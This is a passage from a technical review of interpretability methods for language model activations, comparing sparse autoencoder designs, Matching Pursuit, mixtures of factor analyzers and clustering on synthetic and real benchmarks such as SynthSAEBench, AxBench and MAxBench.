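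The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Cross-talk from 33 other features, each active at a strength of about 4.8, therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{33} \times 4.8 \times 0.036 \approx 1.0$. The activations' average norm of 28 gives the same estimate, because a vector of that length spread evenly over 768 dimensions has a typical component of $28/\sqrt{768} \approx 1.0$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched this norm to layer 10 of the language model Pythia-160M.

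A feature therefore fires with a strength of 4 to 5 against noise of about 1, so $d'$ is between 4 and 5. The AUROC should be between 0.998 and 0.9998 under the equal-variance Gaussian formula. This estimate ignores variation in each feature's strength, which makes detection somewhat harder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked separability directly by training a logistic regression probe on labelled activations for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. On new activations, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.9999, equivalent to a $d'$ of about 5.3, and mean precision, recall and F1 of 0.980, 0.968 and 0.974. The probes probably did slightly better than the estimate because they learned weights that cancel part of the cross-talk from frequent features.

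The best SAE in the original tests had an F1 of only about 0.88, compared with nearly 0.97 for the probes. Population overlap cannot explain this gap, because a JumpReLU latent, like a probe, compares a weighted sum of the activation with a threshold. Encoder weights with an F1 near 0.97 must therefore exist, and SAE training failed to find them. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which had labels and a threshold tuned for F1 on each feature, whereas any positive value counted as firing for an SAE latent.

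### Results for five designs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained every design on 200 million activations, with five runs per setting. The table lists their results at an L0 of 25, sorted by F1. "L1" is the original ReLU design with a penalty on the latents' values.

| Design | F1 | Mean correlation coefficient | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
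| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
| L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

The SAE design with the best reconstruction has the worst F1, so choosing an SAE by its training objective would select the one whose latents detect the true features least well. The design with the best F1 ranks fourth for reconstruction. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.01 for every score in the table, so these differences are not due to chance.

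An SAE of this width that learned exactly the 4,096 most frequent features, and always fired with the correct strengths, would explain roughly 77% of the variance, because it would omit the nine or so rarer features on each activation. An explained variance of 1 is therefore the wrong target. Matching Pursuit explains 83.5%, and the extra reconstruction has to come from latents that mix features or exploit chance overlaps between directions.

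The mean correlation coefficient also has a practical ceiling below 1. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a 2026 follow-up to the benchmark, David Chanin trained 4,096 decoder directions on the true feature strengths, in effect giving the SAE a perfect encoder. The coefficient reached only about 0.87, because the training objective still rewards hedging, so Matryoshka's 0.793 is closer to the practical limit than it looks. Random directions would score about 0.15.

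### Precision, recall and L0

The ranking depends on how many latents may fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with L0 values from 15 to 45 and found that a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision. A latent that fires more readily misses fewer cases of its feature but also responds more often to cross-talk.

| Design | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | Mean correlation coefficient at L0 = 20 | Mean correlation coefficient at L0 = 25 |
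|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 |

Matryoshka leads JumpReLU in F1 by 0.147 at an L0 of 25, but by only 0.036 at an L0 of 20, where BatchTopK has the highest mean correlation coefficient. Matryoshka's decline at low L0 seems to come from latents that almost never fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested dictionary its own training signal for reviving such latents, which reduced their number but did not eliminate them.

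JumpReLU and BatchTopK have a higher F1 with 20 active latents than with 25, the true number of active features among the most frequent 4,096. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption, which lets one latent represent two features. If the SAE must still fire 25 latents, the extra firings are false positives. If only 20 of every 25 firings were correct, precision over all firings would be 0.8.

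For the same two designs, the mean correlation coefficient is slightly higher at an L0 of 25. The L0 that gives the best directions does not necessarily give the best detectors, so a researcher who reports only one of the scores may recommend a different setting depending on which one they choose. The true L0 of a real network is unknown, so comparing designs at a single value could favour whichever design suits that value.

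### Matching Pursuit

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and chooses its latents one at a time. At each step, it finds the dictionary direction $w_l$ with the largest projection on whatever part of the activation remains unexplained, the *residual* $r$, and subtracts that projection:

$$l_t = \arg\max_l\ w_l^\top r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{l_t}^\top r_t)\, w_{l_t}, \qquad r_0 = x.$$

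After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the direction just chosen. If the process chooses the same direction twice, it adds the two contributions.

Matching Pursuit can avoid false detections when features overlap, as the French and legal directions from the opening section show. The English contract lies at the legal direction, $\ell = (0.6, 0.8)$. Its projection on the French direction, $f = (1, 0)$, is 0.6, so a plain ReLU encoder falsely detects some French. Matching Pursuit first selects $\ell$, where the projection is 1, and subtracting that component leaves nothing to attribute to French.

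The French contract at $(1.6, 0.8)$ shows the weakness. Its projections on the two directions are equal, at 1.6. If the method selects $f$ first, it assigns all 1.6 to "French" and leaves $(0, 0.8)$, from which it assigns 0.64 to "legal". Both strengths should be 1. The method identifies both concepts but assigns their shared part to the first one, and it cannot revise that assignment.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Matching Pursuit SAE as a way to recover hierarchies. Its test used 11 parent concepts and nine child concepts, with three children under each of three parents, and made every parent direction orthogonal to every child direction. When siblings overlapped only slightly, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs learned child directions that leaned towards their parents. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children separate but distorted the angles between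 siblings. Only Matching Pursuit reproduced both the parent-child angles and the sibling angles, though it too lost accuracy when siblings overlapped heavily.

On activations from four vision models, Matching Pursuit also reconstructed more of the variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. The directions in its dictionaries overlapped more than those in other SAEs, although the directions it selected for any one activation overlapped less. Costa and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the method captures hierarchical structure. Because the true features were unknown, they could not rule out another explanation, that a dictionary with more overlap gives the method more ways to fit the part of an activation it has not yet reconstructed.

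SynthSAEBench can be used to test that explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which increases the overlap between directions. As overlap grew, explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, where it rose even though F1 and the mean correlation coefficient fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit fits the noise from superposition instead of the features.

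A rough calculation shows that choosing directions one at a time can reconstruct part of a vector even from a random dictionary. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions has a cosine of about 0.14 with any given vector, so subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction removes about 2% of the squared length. After 25 steps, the random dictionary would account for roughly a quarter of the squared length. In 256 dimensions, the same procedure would account for well over half. Part of the reconstruction therefore requires no knowledge of the features, and this part grows as the number of dimensions falls.

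The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Costa and colleagues used 20 concepts and compared the angles between directions, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used far more features than dimensions and also measured when latents fire. Costa and colleagues also warned that the method might work poorly on entangled features, and they did not claim it was better in general.

Evidence from one real model supports the more pessimistic result. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), Chanin trained several of these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same L0, but classifiers using one or 16 of their latents were worse at detecting labelled concepts. The matching pursuit SAEs also showed more absorption, which a method for hierarchies should reduce. Chanin cautions that the analysis was not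 rigorous because it covered only a few SAEs on one layer.

### Co-occurrence and uneven strengths

Stronger correlation between features had small effects. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlation scale from 0 to 0.25, explained variance increased for every design except Matryoshka, which suffered from latents that rarely fired. They attribute the better reconstruction to latents that mix features that often fire together. F1 fell slightly, and the mean correlation coefficient showed no clear pattern.

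The experiment covered only weak correlations. At the standard scale, the correlation between two features' Gaussian numbers is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. If two features each fire 1% of the time and their numbers have a correlation of 0.05, they would fire together about 1.4 times as often as independent features. The published procedure also shrinks all the correlations if any feature would otherwise depend too heavily on the shared factors. With 25 factors and 16,384 features, this shrinking should begin at a scale of about 0.13, so the settings from 0.13 to 0.25 would have nearly the same correlations, typically about 0.08.

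In a separate test, changing the rank from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say this is because rank changes the pattern of correlations but not their strength. But by their formula, the typical correlation grows with the square root of the rank, so it should have risen about tenfold, from 0.006 to 0.06. The effect was more likely small because even a correlation of 0.06 is weak.

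The hierarchy creates much stronger co-occurrence. If "vehicle" fires on 10% of activations, "bus" fires alongside it ten times as often as it would if the two were independent. With trees deeper than the standard ones (two children per parent and six levels below the root), Matryoshka still had the highest F1 and mean correlation coefficient, and Matching Pursuit still had the highest explained variance.

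The spread of firing strengths mattered more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature's firing strength the same standard deviation. As they raised it from 0.5 to 10, the mean correlation coefficient improved for every design, but F1 fell. They suggest that very strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak firings are hard to distinguish from cross-talk. L1 SAEs had the best mean correlation coefficient at high spread, and nobody has explained why.

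Some of the fall in F1 may come from the scoring. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the Gaussian strength is negative for 31% of firings, and the generator sets those strengths to zero. The published definition still counts these cases as firings, but no detector can find a feature that adds nothing to the activation. If the software follows that definition, recall at this setting cannot exceed about 0.69 without lucky guesses. The very large strengths at this setting also double the cross-talk to about 2.

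### Closing the gap to the probes

In the follow-up study, Chanin gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 the benchmark, told it to improve the scores, and let it propose and run experiments with occasional suggestions. The best SAE F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and later to 0.97, level with the probes. The mean correlation coefficient rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

The new design is a Matryoshka SAE with several changes. Training starts with a high L0 and lowers it gradually, and the latents are re-sorted by how often they fire, which puts frequent features in the smaller nested dictionaries. The most unusual change came from LISTA, a sparse coding method from a 2010 paper. The SAE encodes the activation, passes the reconstruction error back through the encoder, and adds 30% of the result to the first encoding before selecting the final latents.

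This correction reduces cross-talk somewhat as Matching Pursuit does, and it has the same danger. More than three rounds increased explained variance but made the latents follow the true features less well. A commenter on the study reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different correction, which switches off latents whose removal would not harm the reconstruction. That result has less support, but if it holds, a linear probe is not the upper limit for detection.

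These scores confirm that the original shortfall came from the SAEs. They also show that a latent can fire almost exactly when it should even though its direction is imprecise. Earlier cases showed the reverse, with matched latents that had nearly perfect directions but never fired. The improvements may not carry over to other data, because the search optimized the score directly on one artificial model, and Chanin suspects that it partly adapted to that model's quirks. The LISTA correction at 30% appeared to fail on language models, and weaker versions gave results too noisy to interpret.

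### What the artificial activations leave out

Every concept in SynthSAEBench is a single direction by construction. The generator has no curved concepts, such as a circle for the days of the week, so the scores cannot show whether a method would recover them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they would like to add curved features but that scoring SAEs on them is difficult. They also acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model.

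Most of the benchmark's settings can't be checked, because the number of features in a real network, their frequencies and their correlations are all unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify the amount of direction overlap by estimating that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have a similar mean maximum cosine. But matching the overlap doesn't determine the amount of cross-talk, which depends mainly on how many features are active at once. In 2,000 dimensions, it would take about 89 active features of the same strength to produce the benchmark's level of cross-talk, and the number active in a real network is unknown.

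Activations with and without a given feature probably overlap much less in the benchmark than in real networks. In the benchmark, about 99% of the activations with a typical feature should score above the 98th percentile of those without it. For materials in images, Goldberg and colleagues found an average of only about 40%, although imperfect labels may explain some of the difference. The benchmark's widest spread of feature strengths comes closer to that result, with about half scoring above the threshold. Rankings from the standard setting are therefore weak evidence of how methods perform when populations overlap heavily, and a different method had the highest mean correlation coefficient in the one experiment that approaches such overlap.

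Random directions are a further simplification. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers used artificial activations to check a method for analysing SAE errors. The method worked as expected on activations made from a trained SAE's directions, but not on sparse sums of random vectors. They suspect that the random vectors lacked structure present in the SAE's directions. In SynthSAEBench, features fire in a hierarchy, but a child feature's direction is no closer to its parent's than to any other feature's.

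Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the benchmark is a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of linear directions, so a design that fails when this assumption holds exactly is unlikely to work on a language model. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on real models, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also uses it to check other benchmarks.

The argument holds only if the problem that causes the failure is at least as severe in real activations. Cross-talk between neighbouring directions may be less severe there, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even trillions of features would overlap less in the wider activations of a modern language model. A design that fails only because directions are crowded could therefore do better in a larger network. The results on Gemma-2-2B make that less likely for Matching Pursuit, but other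 designs would need their own tests on real activations.

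## Tests on the activations of real language models

Language models do not come with a list of true features, as artificial benchmarks do, so researchers have to judge a discovered cluster or latent indirectly. They test whether it detects a concept that people have labelled, whether the inputs that belong to it have something in common, or whether pushing activations towards it changes the model's output in the expected way.

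A discovery can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a method returns a region that holds only tokens from French contracts. Its examples are alike, so it passes a test of coherence. Moving an English activation into the region would probably make the model write French, so the region also seems to control "French". But it fails as a detector of French because it misses French text of other kinds, such as novels.

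### AxBench

Much of the scoring in this area comes from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues. A language model writes texts with and without each of 500 concepts, working from a short description of each. In the detection half, every method scores these texts, and the AUROC measures how well the scores rank texts with the concept above those without it. The AUROC does not reflect how rare the concept would be in ordinary text.

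In the steering half, researchers change the activations while the model answers an unrelated instruction. A second language model then grades the answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The final score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any grade is zero. A method that makes the model repeat "contract" endlessly therefore earns nothing.

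Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines beat SAEs at both steering and detecting concepts. Prompting, which asks the model in words to bring in the concept, steered best, and the difference of means was among the best detectors. But the difference of means uses labelled examples of the concept being tested, whereas an SAE learns its latents without labels. Part of the gap therefore comes from not knowing the concepts in advance.

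### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran and colleagues looked for regions instead of directions. Their low-rank Gaussian mixture is a *mixture of factor analyzers*, in which component $k$ produces an activation as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_R), \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

The centroid $\mu_k$ gives the position of the region. The $R$ columns of $W_k$, called *loadings*, are the directions in which activations inside the region mainly vary. The diagonal matrix $\Psi$ holds leftover noise and is the same for every component. The density of all activations is the mixture formula from the opening section, with the component covariance

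$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi.$$

This form makes large mixtures practical. A full covariance for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, would need about 2.7 million numbers per component, while ten loadings need 23,040.

The model describes an activation as the centroid of its region plus an offset $W_k \hat z$, where $\hat z$ is the expected value of $z$ given the activation. In a region of contract tokens, for example, the offset could encode whether the contract is French. The method can therefore represent two concepts at once even when it assigns the activation to a single region.

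Its membership is formally soft, but it usually assigns almost all the weight to one region. If two equally common Gaussians have the same covariance and are a Mahalanobis distance of 5 apart, the typical odds in favour of the correct one are about 270,000 to 1. At a distance of 10, they are about $e^{50}$ to 1.

Individual loadings have no fixed meaning because the axes inside a Gaussian component are arbitrary. The data determine only the subspace that the loadings span.

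Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components per mixture. Each training run started from k-means centroids and used gradient descent to maximise the likelihood of 100 million activations. Every component had ten loadings.

Some of the resulting components were *narrow*, covering one word or a fixed pattern, such as the token "National". Others were *broad*, covering a theme such as film genres. The share of narrow components grew with the total number. Most of Llama's components stayed broad even at 32,000, whereas Gemma's shifted towards single tokens. A language model labelled the components as narrow or broad, and its labels matched those of three people on all 29 test cases.

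The labels for loadings are less reliable. Shafran and colleagues classed each end of a loading as semantic or syntactic, and reported that narrow components had more syntactic variation. Human annotators agreed only weakly on this distinction, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The loadings the annotators judged also depended on an arbitrary rotation.

Emotions span several neighbouring components, with separate ones for happiness and surprise. To measure how common this is, Shafran and colleagues took 670 components from the mixtures with 8,000 components and asked a language model how many of each one's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one neighbour shared the theme for 61% of the components, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. These figures give an average of 1.17 neighbours out of three, so about six in ten did not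 share the theme. Nearness between centroids is a useful hint about which components belong together, but it would be a poor rule for merging them automatically.

In a comparison of interpretability by Shafran and colleagues, the mixture scored much higher than the SAEs. For 50 activations per method, they added up the lengths of the vectors in each decomposition and computed the share that came from interpretable parts. This share averaged 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for the SAEs. However, the two methods were tested differently. People judged whether an offset placed the activation among similar examples, while a language model judged whether a stored description of an SAE latent fitted the context.

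The length weighting also favours centroids. A centroid includes the mean that all activations share, while an SAE typically stores that mean in a bias that the calculation leaves out. Suppose the shared mean has length 10, the region-specific part is perpendicular to it with length 3, and the offset has length 2. The centroid then contributes 84% of the total length, so a readable centroid guarantees a score of 0.84 even if every offset is meaningless.

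Results were closer on reconstruction. K-means with the same number of regions had 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's squared error, so the loadings capture real variation. In the study's table, SAEs did better than the 32,000-component mixture at only two of the four layers, although the text describes them as better in all settings. The mixture's error was slightly lower at the later Gemma layer and much lower at the earlier Llama layer (0.004 against 0.023).

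### Localisation and steering with mixtures

Localisation tests whether a method isolates the part of an activation that carries one variable. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy the selected part from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as expected. The RAVEL task does this for facts about a city. If the copied part carries only "country", the model's answers should place Paris in the other city's country but leave its language unchanged. The other task, MCQA, applies the test to the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

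For every unsupervised method, a supervised step chose which components or latents to copy. The table shows percentage accuracy. The masking baseline selects individual coordinates of the activation. DAS, the strongest supervised method, learns a subspace from labelled examples.

| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
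| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAE everywhere, but it had the advantage of being trained on the benchmark's own training inputs. Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures for these tasks, with 25 or 50 components for cities and 100 or 250 for answer positions, while the SAEs had been trained earlier on general text. A fairer comparison would use the large mixtures from the first experiment, or SAEs trained on the benchmark's training inputs.

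The scores for countries and languages also overstate how well the methods work. In the last layers of both models, the SAE and the masking baseline settle at about 50% for country and 55% for language, which may be the scores an ineffective intervention would get. If so, the mixture's 60% for country in Gemma is about ten points better than an ineffective intervention, and DAS's score is about 18 points better. It is unclear why the mixture stays near its best score in those layers.

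When Shafran and colleagues allowed only centroids, Gemma's scores on the city task barely changed, but accuracy on answer positions fell from 80% to 39%. They take this as evidence that regions carry facts about cities, while answer positions depend on variation within a region.

A single factor analyzer, which has one centroid and therefore no regions, matched the mixture on the city task. This is possible because the centres of six continents span at most five dimensions, and one analyzer with ten or twenty loadings can contain them all. So the city results, where the mixture did best, don't support dividing the space into regions. The evidence for doing so comes from answer positions, where the single analyzer reached only 35% in both models.

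For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way to a centroid,

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k,$$

and let the model continue the words "I think that". They tested 250 random centroids or latents per layer. For each, they kept the strength $\alpha$ with the best harmonic mean of concept and fluency grades. The mixture's median score was about double that of SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although Llama's earlier layer was an exception. A supervised steering method and prompting both did better than any unsupervised method.

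The advantage came from stronger concept expression, but fluency was somewhat lower on average. On Gemma, fluency grades averaged 0.84 to 0.90 for the mixtures and 0.97 to 1.00 for SAEs. The doubling may also overstate the typical gain. In a smaller test on 100 units of each kind at Gemma's later layer, the *mean* scores were 0.24 for centroids and 0.195 for latents, both far below the maximum of 2.

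Steering a unit counted as successful if the output matched that unit's description. A broad description such as "films" is easier to match than a specific one, so part of the mixture's advantage may come from its broader themes. However, mixtures with more and narrower components steered about as well as smaller mixtures, which is evidence against this explanation.

### Partitions by distance

Other methods divide the space using distances alone. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Jessica Rumbelow sets the size of the regions with a distance threshold instead of choosing their number. *Leader clustering*, the textbook version of such a procedure, compares activations one at a time with a list of stored exemplars. If the nearest exemplar is within the threshold, the activation joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise, it becomes a new exemplar.

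The method needs only one pass through the data, and it gives rare activations far from everything else their own regions, whereas k-means would tend to absorb them. But this simple version is sensitive to the order of the data and to noise in the exemplars. For the two round populations from earlier, with 768 dimensions and a $d'$ of 5, assigning activations to the nearer of the two true means gives 99.4% accuracy. If the representatives are instead one random activation from each population, accuracy falls to about 60%, because the line between them points mostly in a random direction. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions, so the loss would be smaller for them.

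K-means averages this noise away. In an informal experiment from 2026, a researcher applied it recursively to activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researcher subtracted the mean from each activation, scaled the result to length one, and clustered a million of these vectors into 64 groups. The researcher then split every group in two, repeating this for five rounds to get 2,048 clusters.

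Many clusters had an obvious theme, such as verbs, place names or biomedical terms, but the tree was less orderly. A cluster of nouns split neatly into physical things and social or abstract ones, but the first split in a cluster of verbs left "is", "was" and "are" on both sides.

The researcher then measured coherence with a *decoy test*. A language model judge was given two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token marked in each snippet. The real set came from one cluster and the decoy set from 20 different clusters. The judge had to pick the real set, so random guessing would be right half the time. Across 500 trials per setting, the judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for latents from a 65,536-latent SAE at the same layer.

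As the researcher points out, this comparison is less fair than it seems, because each set contained the 20 best examples and the clusters had far more candidates to choose from. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 activations, so the chosen snippets were the top 0.01%. The researcher estimated that each latent had only 39 candidates, so its 20 snippets would be about half of them and would include many weak activations.

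That estimate divides 2.55 million activations by the number of latents, as if only one latent fired at a time. If the 2.55 million are tokens and 50 latents fire on each, each latent would have about 2,000 candidates, and the snippets would be the top 1%. The handicap would still be large, but it does not fully explain the clusters' accuracy, which stayed near-perfect with 2,048 clusters, when each had only about 5,000 candidates.

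Even with equal numbers of candidates, the decoy test would show only that the most typical examples are alike. A cluster made up of one common word would pass easily. The test also doesn't cover the bulk of a cluster, where populations overlap, or instances of the concept outside the cluster. Its scores are near-perfect at every level of the tree, so they can't help in choosing the number of clusters.

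The researcher also replaced the activation at the last token of a prompt with one that pointed towards a cluster's centroid. After "import java", a centroid for the package name "org" made the model continue as if the prompt had ended in "org". A centroid for full stops made it start a new sentence. These two published examples show that a centroid is a realistic activation that the model can use. They are weak evidence that the clusters are concepts, since inserting any single activation from the token "org" might have had the same effect.

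### Do regions capture conjunctions?

The main objection to hard regions is that they capture conjunctions of concepts. An activation belongs to one region but usually has many properties, so a fine partition tends to produce regions like "French and legal", as in the clustering with four combinations. For example, three of the Qwen clusters match the word "in", one after verbs, one in medical text and one at the start of a sentence. Each cluster combines the word with a context, and other words in medical text presumably have their own clusters.

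This makes detection worse. If a concept is spread evenly over ten regions, the best single region has a recall of 0.1, so its F1 cannot exceed about 0.18, even if every activation in it belongs to the concept. Combining the regions would fix this, but without labels nobody knows which ones belong together.

The mixture partly solves this problem, because its offsets can capture what the choice of region leaves out. In the region for "National", one loading promotes "League" and "Football", and another promotes "Commission" and "Congress". In a Gemma region for "developing", different loadings promote words about diseases, countries and drugs. The context can therefore still be read within each region. But each region has its own loadings, and the mixture does not link "medical" in the region for "in" to "medical" in the region for "of", whereas an SAE can represent both with a single latent.

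SAEs can also merge concepts, since the pressure towards few active latents favours a combined "red triangle" latent over separate ones for "red" and "triangle". But a dictionary can represent two concepts separately everywhere in the space, though it sometimes fails to learn this, while a hard partition without offsets cannot.

One argument for regions is that the network itself may use conjunctions of properties as units. Different words tend to follow "in" after a verb and "in" at the start of a sentence, so it would be useful for the network to represent them differently. Steering towards a centroid can't test whether the network does this, because it changes all the region's properties together. If steering towards the centroid for French contracts makes the model write French, the unit could still be either "French" or "French contract".

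Comparing directions across regions would be more informative. One could compute the difference in mean activation between medical and other tokens within each of the regions for "in", "of" and "with". If the three differences are parallel, one global direction describes "medical" and the regions add little. If they differ in direction, a dictionary would need several latents for the concept, and a local description would have an advantage. The published experiments with these methods do not include this comparison.

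### Sampling from a region with MAxBench

Testing a centroid checks only one point of a region. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) instead draws many points from each recovered representation to test whether all of it belongs to the concept (*exclusivity*) and whether it covers the whole concept (*completeness*). The paper compares these properties to precision and recall.

The benchmark has six concepts with many instances each: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each instance, a language model wrote 100 sentences that end in its name, such as one that describes the Great Pyramid's country and ends in "Egypt". The team recorded the activation just before the name. For the first four concepts, they repeatedly withheld either a whole category, such as birds, or random instances, so that a method had to work from incomplete data.

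Most of the ten methods return an offset $b$ and a matrix $L$ whose $k$ columns span a subspace. A sampled point $p$ and the intervention on an activation $h$ are

$$p = Lz + b, \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I_k), \qquad h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,p.$$

Each setting produced 150 answers, 30 for each of five test prompts. Every answer is graded for concept, instruction and fluency, as in AxBench. A new *diversity* score, also from 0 to 2, measures how evenly the whole set of answers covers instances such as "lion" and categories such as "mammal". It combines the entropy over instances with the entropy over categories. The final MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of all four scores.

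The table gives average scores on two sizes of Gemma-3, on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen-3.5-4B. It includes a baseline that adds noise in every direction around the concept's mean.

| Method | Gemma 1B | Gemma 27B | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Differences between class means | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
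| Mixture of factor analyzers | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| SAE latents | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Single difference of means | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Noise around the mean | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

No method consistently beats prompting, which agrees with AxBench. Prompting loses only on the smallest model, which often fails to mention the concept when asked. The larger models mention it almost every time when prompted, though prompting covers categories less evenly than the best subspaces. In Llama, category entropy was 0.62 for prompting and 0.75 for factor analysis.

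The MAxBench score penalizes unreliable methods less than the AxBench score does. Appapogu and colleagues appear to have computed the AxBench score by taking the harmonic mean of each answer's grades and then averaging across answers, but the MAxBench score by averaging the grades first and then taking the harmonic mean. If half the answers get 2 for everything and the other half get 0 for the concept and 2 for the rest, the first calculation gives 1 and the second gives 1.5. On Gemma-3-27B, factor analysis trails prompting by 0.66 on the AxBench score but only 0.30 on the MAxBench score.

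Subspaces with an offset did clearly better than single directions or subspaces through the origin. Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to the offset, because setting $b$ to zero lowered the scores on every model. This result follows partly from the published sampling rule. Without an offset, $p$ and $-p$ are equally likely, so half the samples from a steering direction point away from the concept. A method that worked perfectly in one direction and never in the other would average a concept grade of 1 out of 2. The single difference of means scored between 0.40 and 0.75. Steering normally uses only the sign that promotes the concept, so the comparison is weak evidence against directions as such.

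The noise baseline was meant to test whether the directions in $L$ matter once the offset is right. On Gemma-3-1B it came close to the subspace methods, which suggests that the directions matter little, but on the other models it failed badly. The size of the noise could explain some of that failure. At the same $\sigma$, noise in all 4,096 dimensions of Llama's activations is about 23 times as long as noise in eight dimensions. Llama's fluency grade under this baseline was only 0.64, which is consistent with the noise damaging the activations.

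An offset can also capture more than the concept. All the sentences stop just before a name, so their mean activation may encode "a noun is about to follow" or "this sentence is a definition" as well as "animal". These shared properties could help the model output an animal's name even though they aren't part of the concept.

The mixture was at a disadvantage in this test. Appapogu and colleagues trained it on general text with 9,000 components, then used labels to pick the single component most specific to each concept. If "animal" is spread across several components, as Shafran and colleagues' results suggest, no single component can cover the whole concept. The results varied widely. For days of the week, the mixture scored 1.55 on Qwen and 0.32 on Llama. But it produced many instances absent from the concept data, including 65 countries on Gemma-3-1B, compared with 36 for the next-best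 method.

The days of the week also allowed a test of curved shapes. A closed curve through the centroids of the seven days scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, higher than the 1.87 for prompting. On Llama, the curve scored 1.71, lower than several flat subspaces, which scored up to 1.81. A flat subspace that contains the circle can evidently do well even though it also contains the circle's empty middle. The curve method also requires knowing the order of the values beforehand.

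### Which overlaps the tests exercise

These tests rarely control overlap, so a good score may come from concepts that were easy to separate.

| Test | Co-occurrence | Direction overlap | Population overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench detection | Labels for only one concept at a time | Unknown | Tested on written examples |
| Decoy test | Ignored | Unknown | Avoided, since it uses the most typical examples |
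| Localisation of facts about cities | Tested | Unknown | Tested only indirectly |
| Steering towards centroids | Ignored | Unknown | Avoided, since it uses only the centre |
| MAxBench | Ignored | Unknown | Partly tested by samples away from the centre |

The city task comes closest to testing concepts that co-occur. A city's country, language and continent nearly always go together, so a region for "cities in France" encodes all three. Copying the whole region would change the country, as intended, but also the language and often the continent. The modest accuracy on country and language suggests that separating such concepts is hard for every method compared, including the supervised ones.

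MAxBench's exclusivity score would not catch the same mistake, because the judge checks only whether an answer mentions an animal. A region for "animals in children's stories" could get full marks for the concept if its answers name animals clearly. The instruction grade would drop only if the story took the answer off topic, and the diversity score would drop only if the stories featured some animals more often than others.

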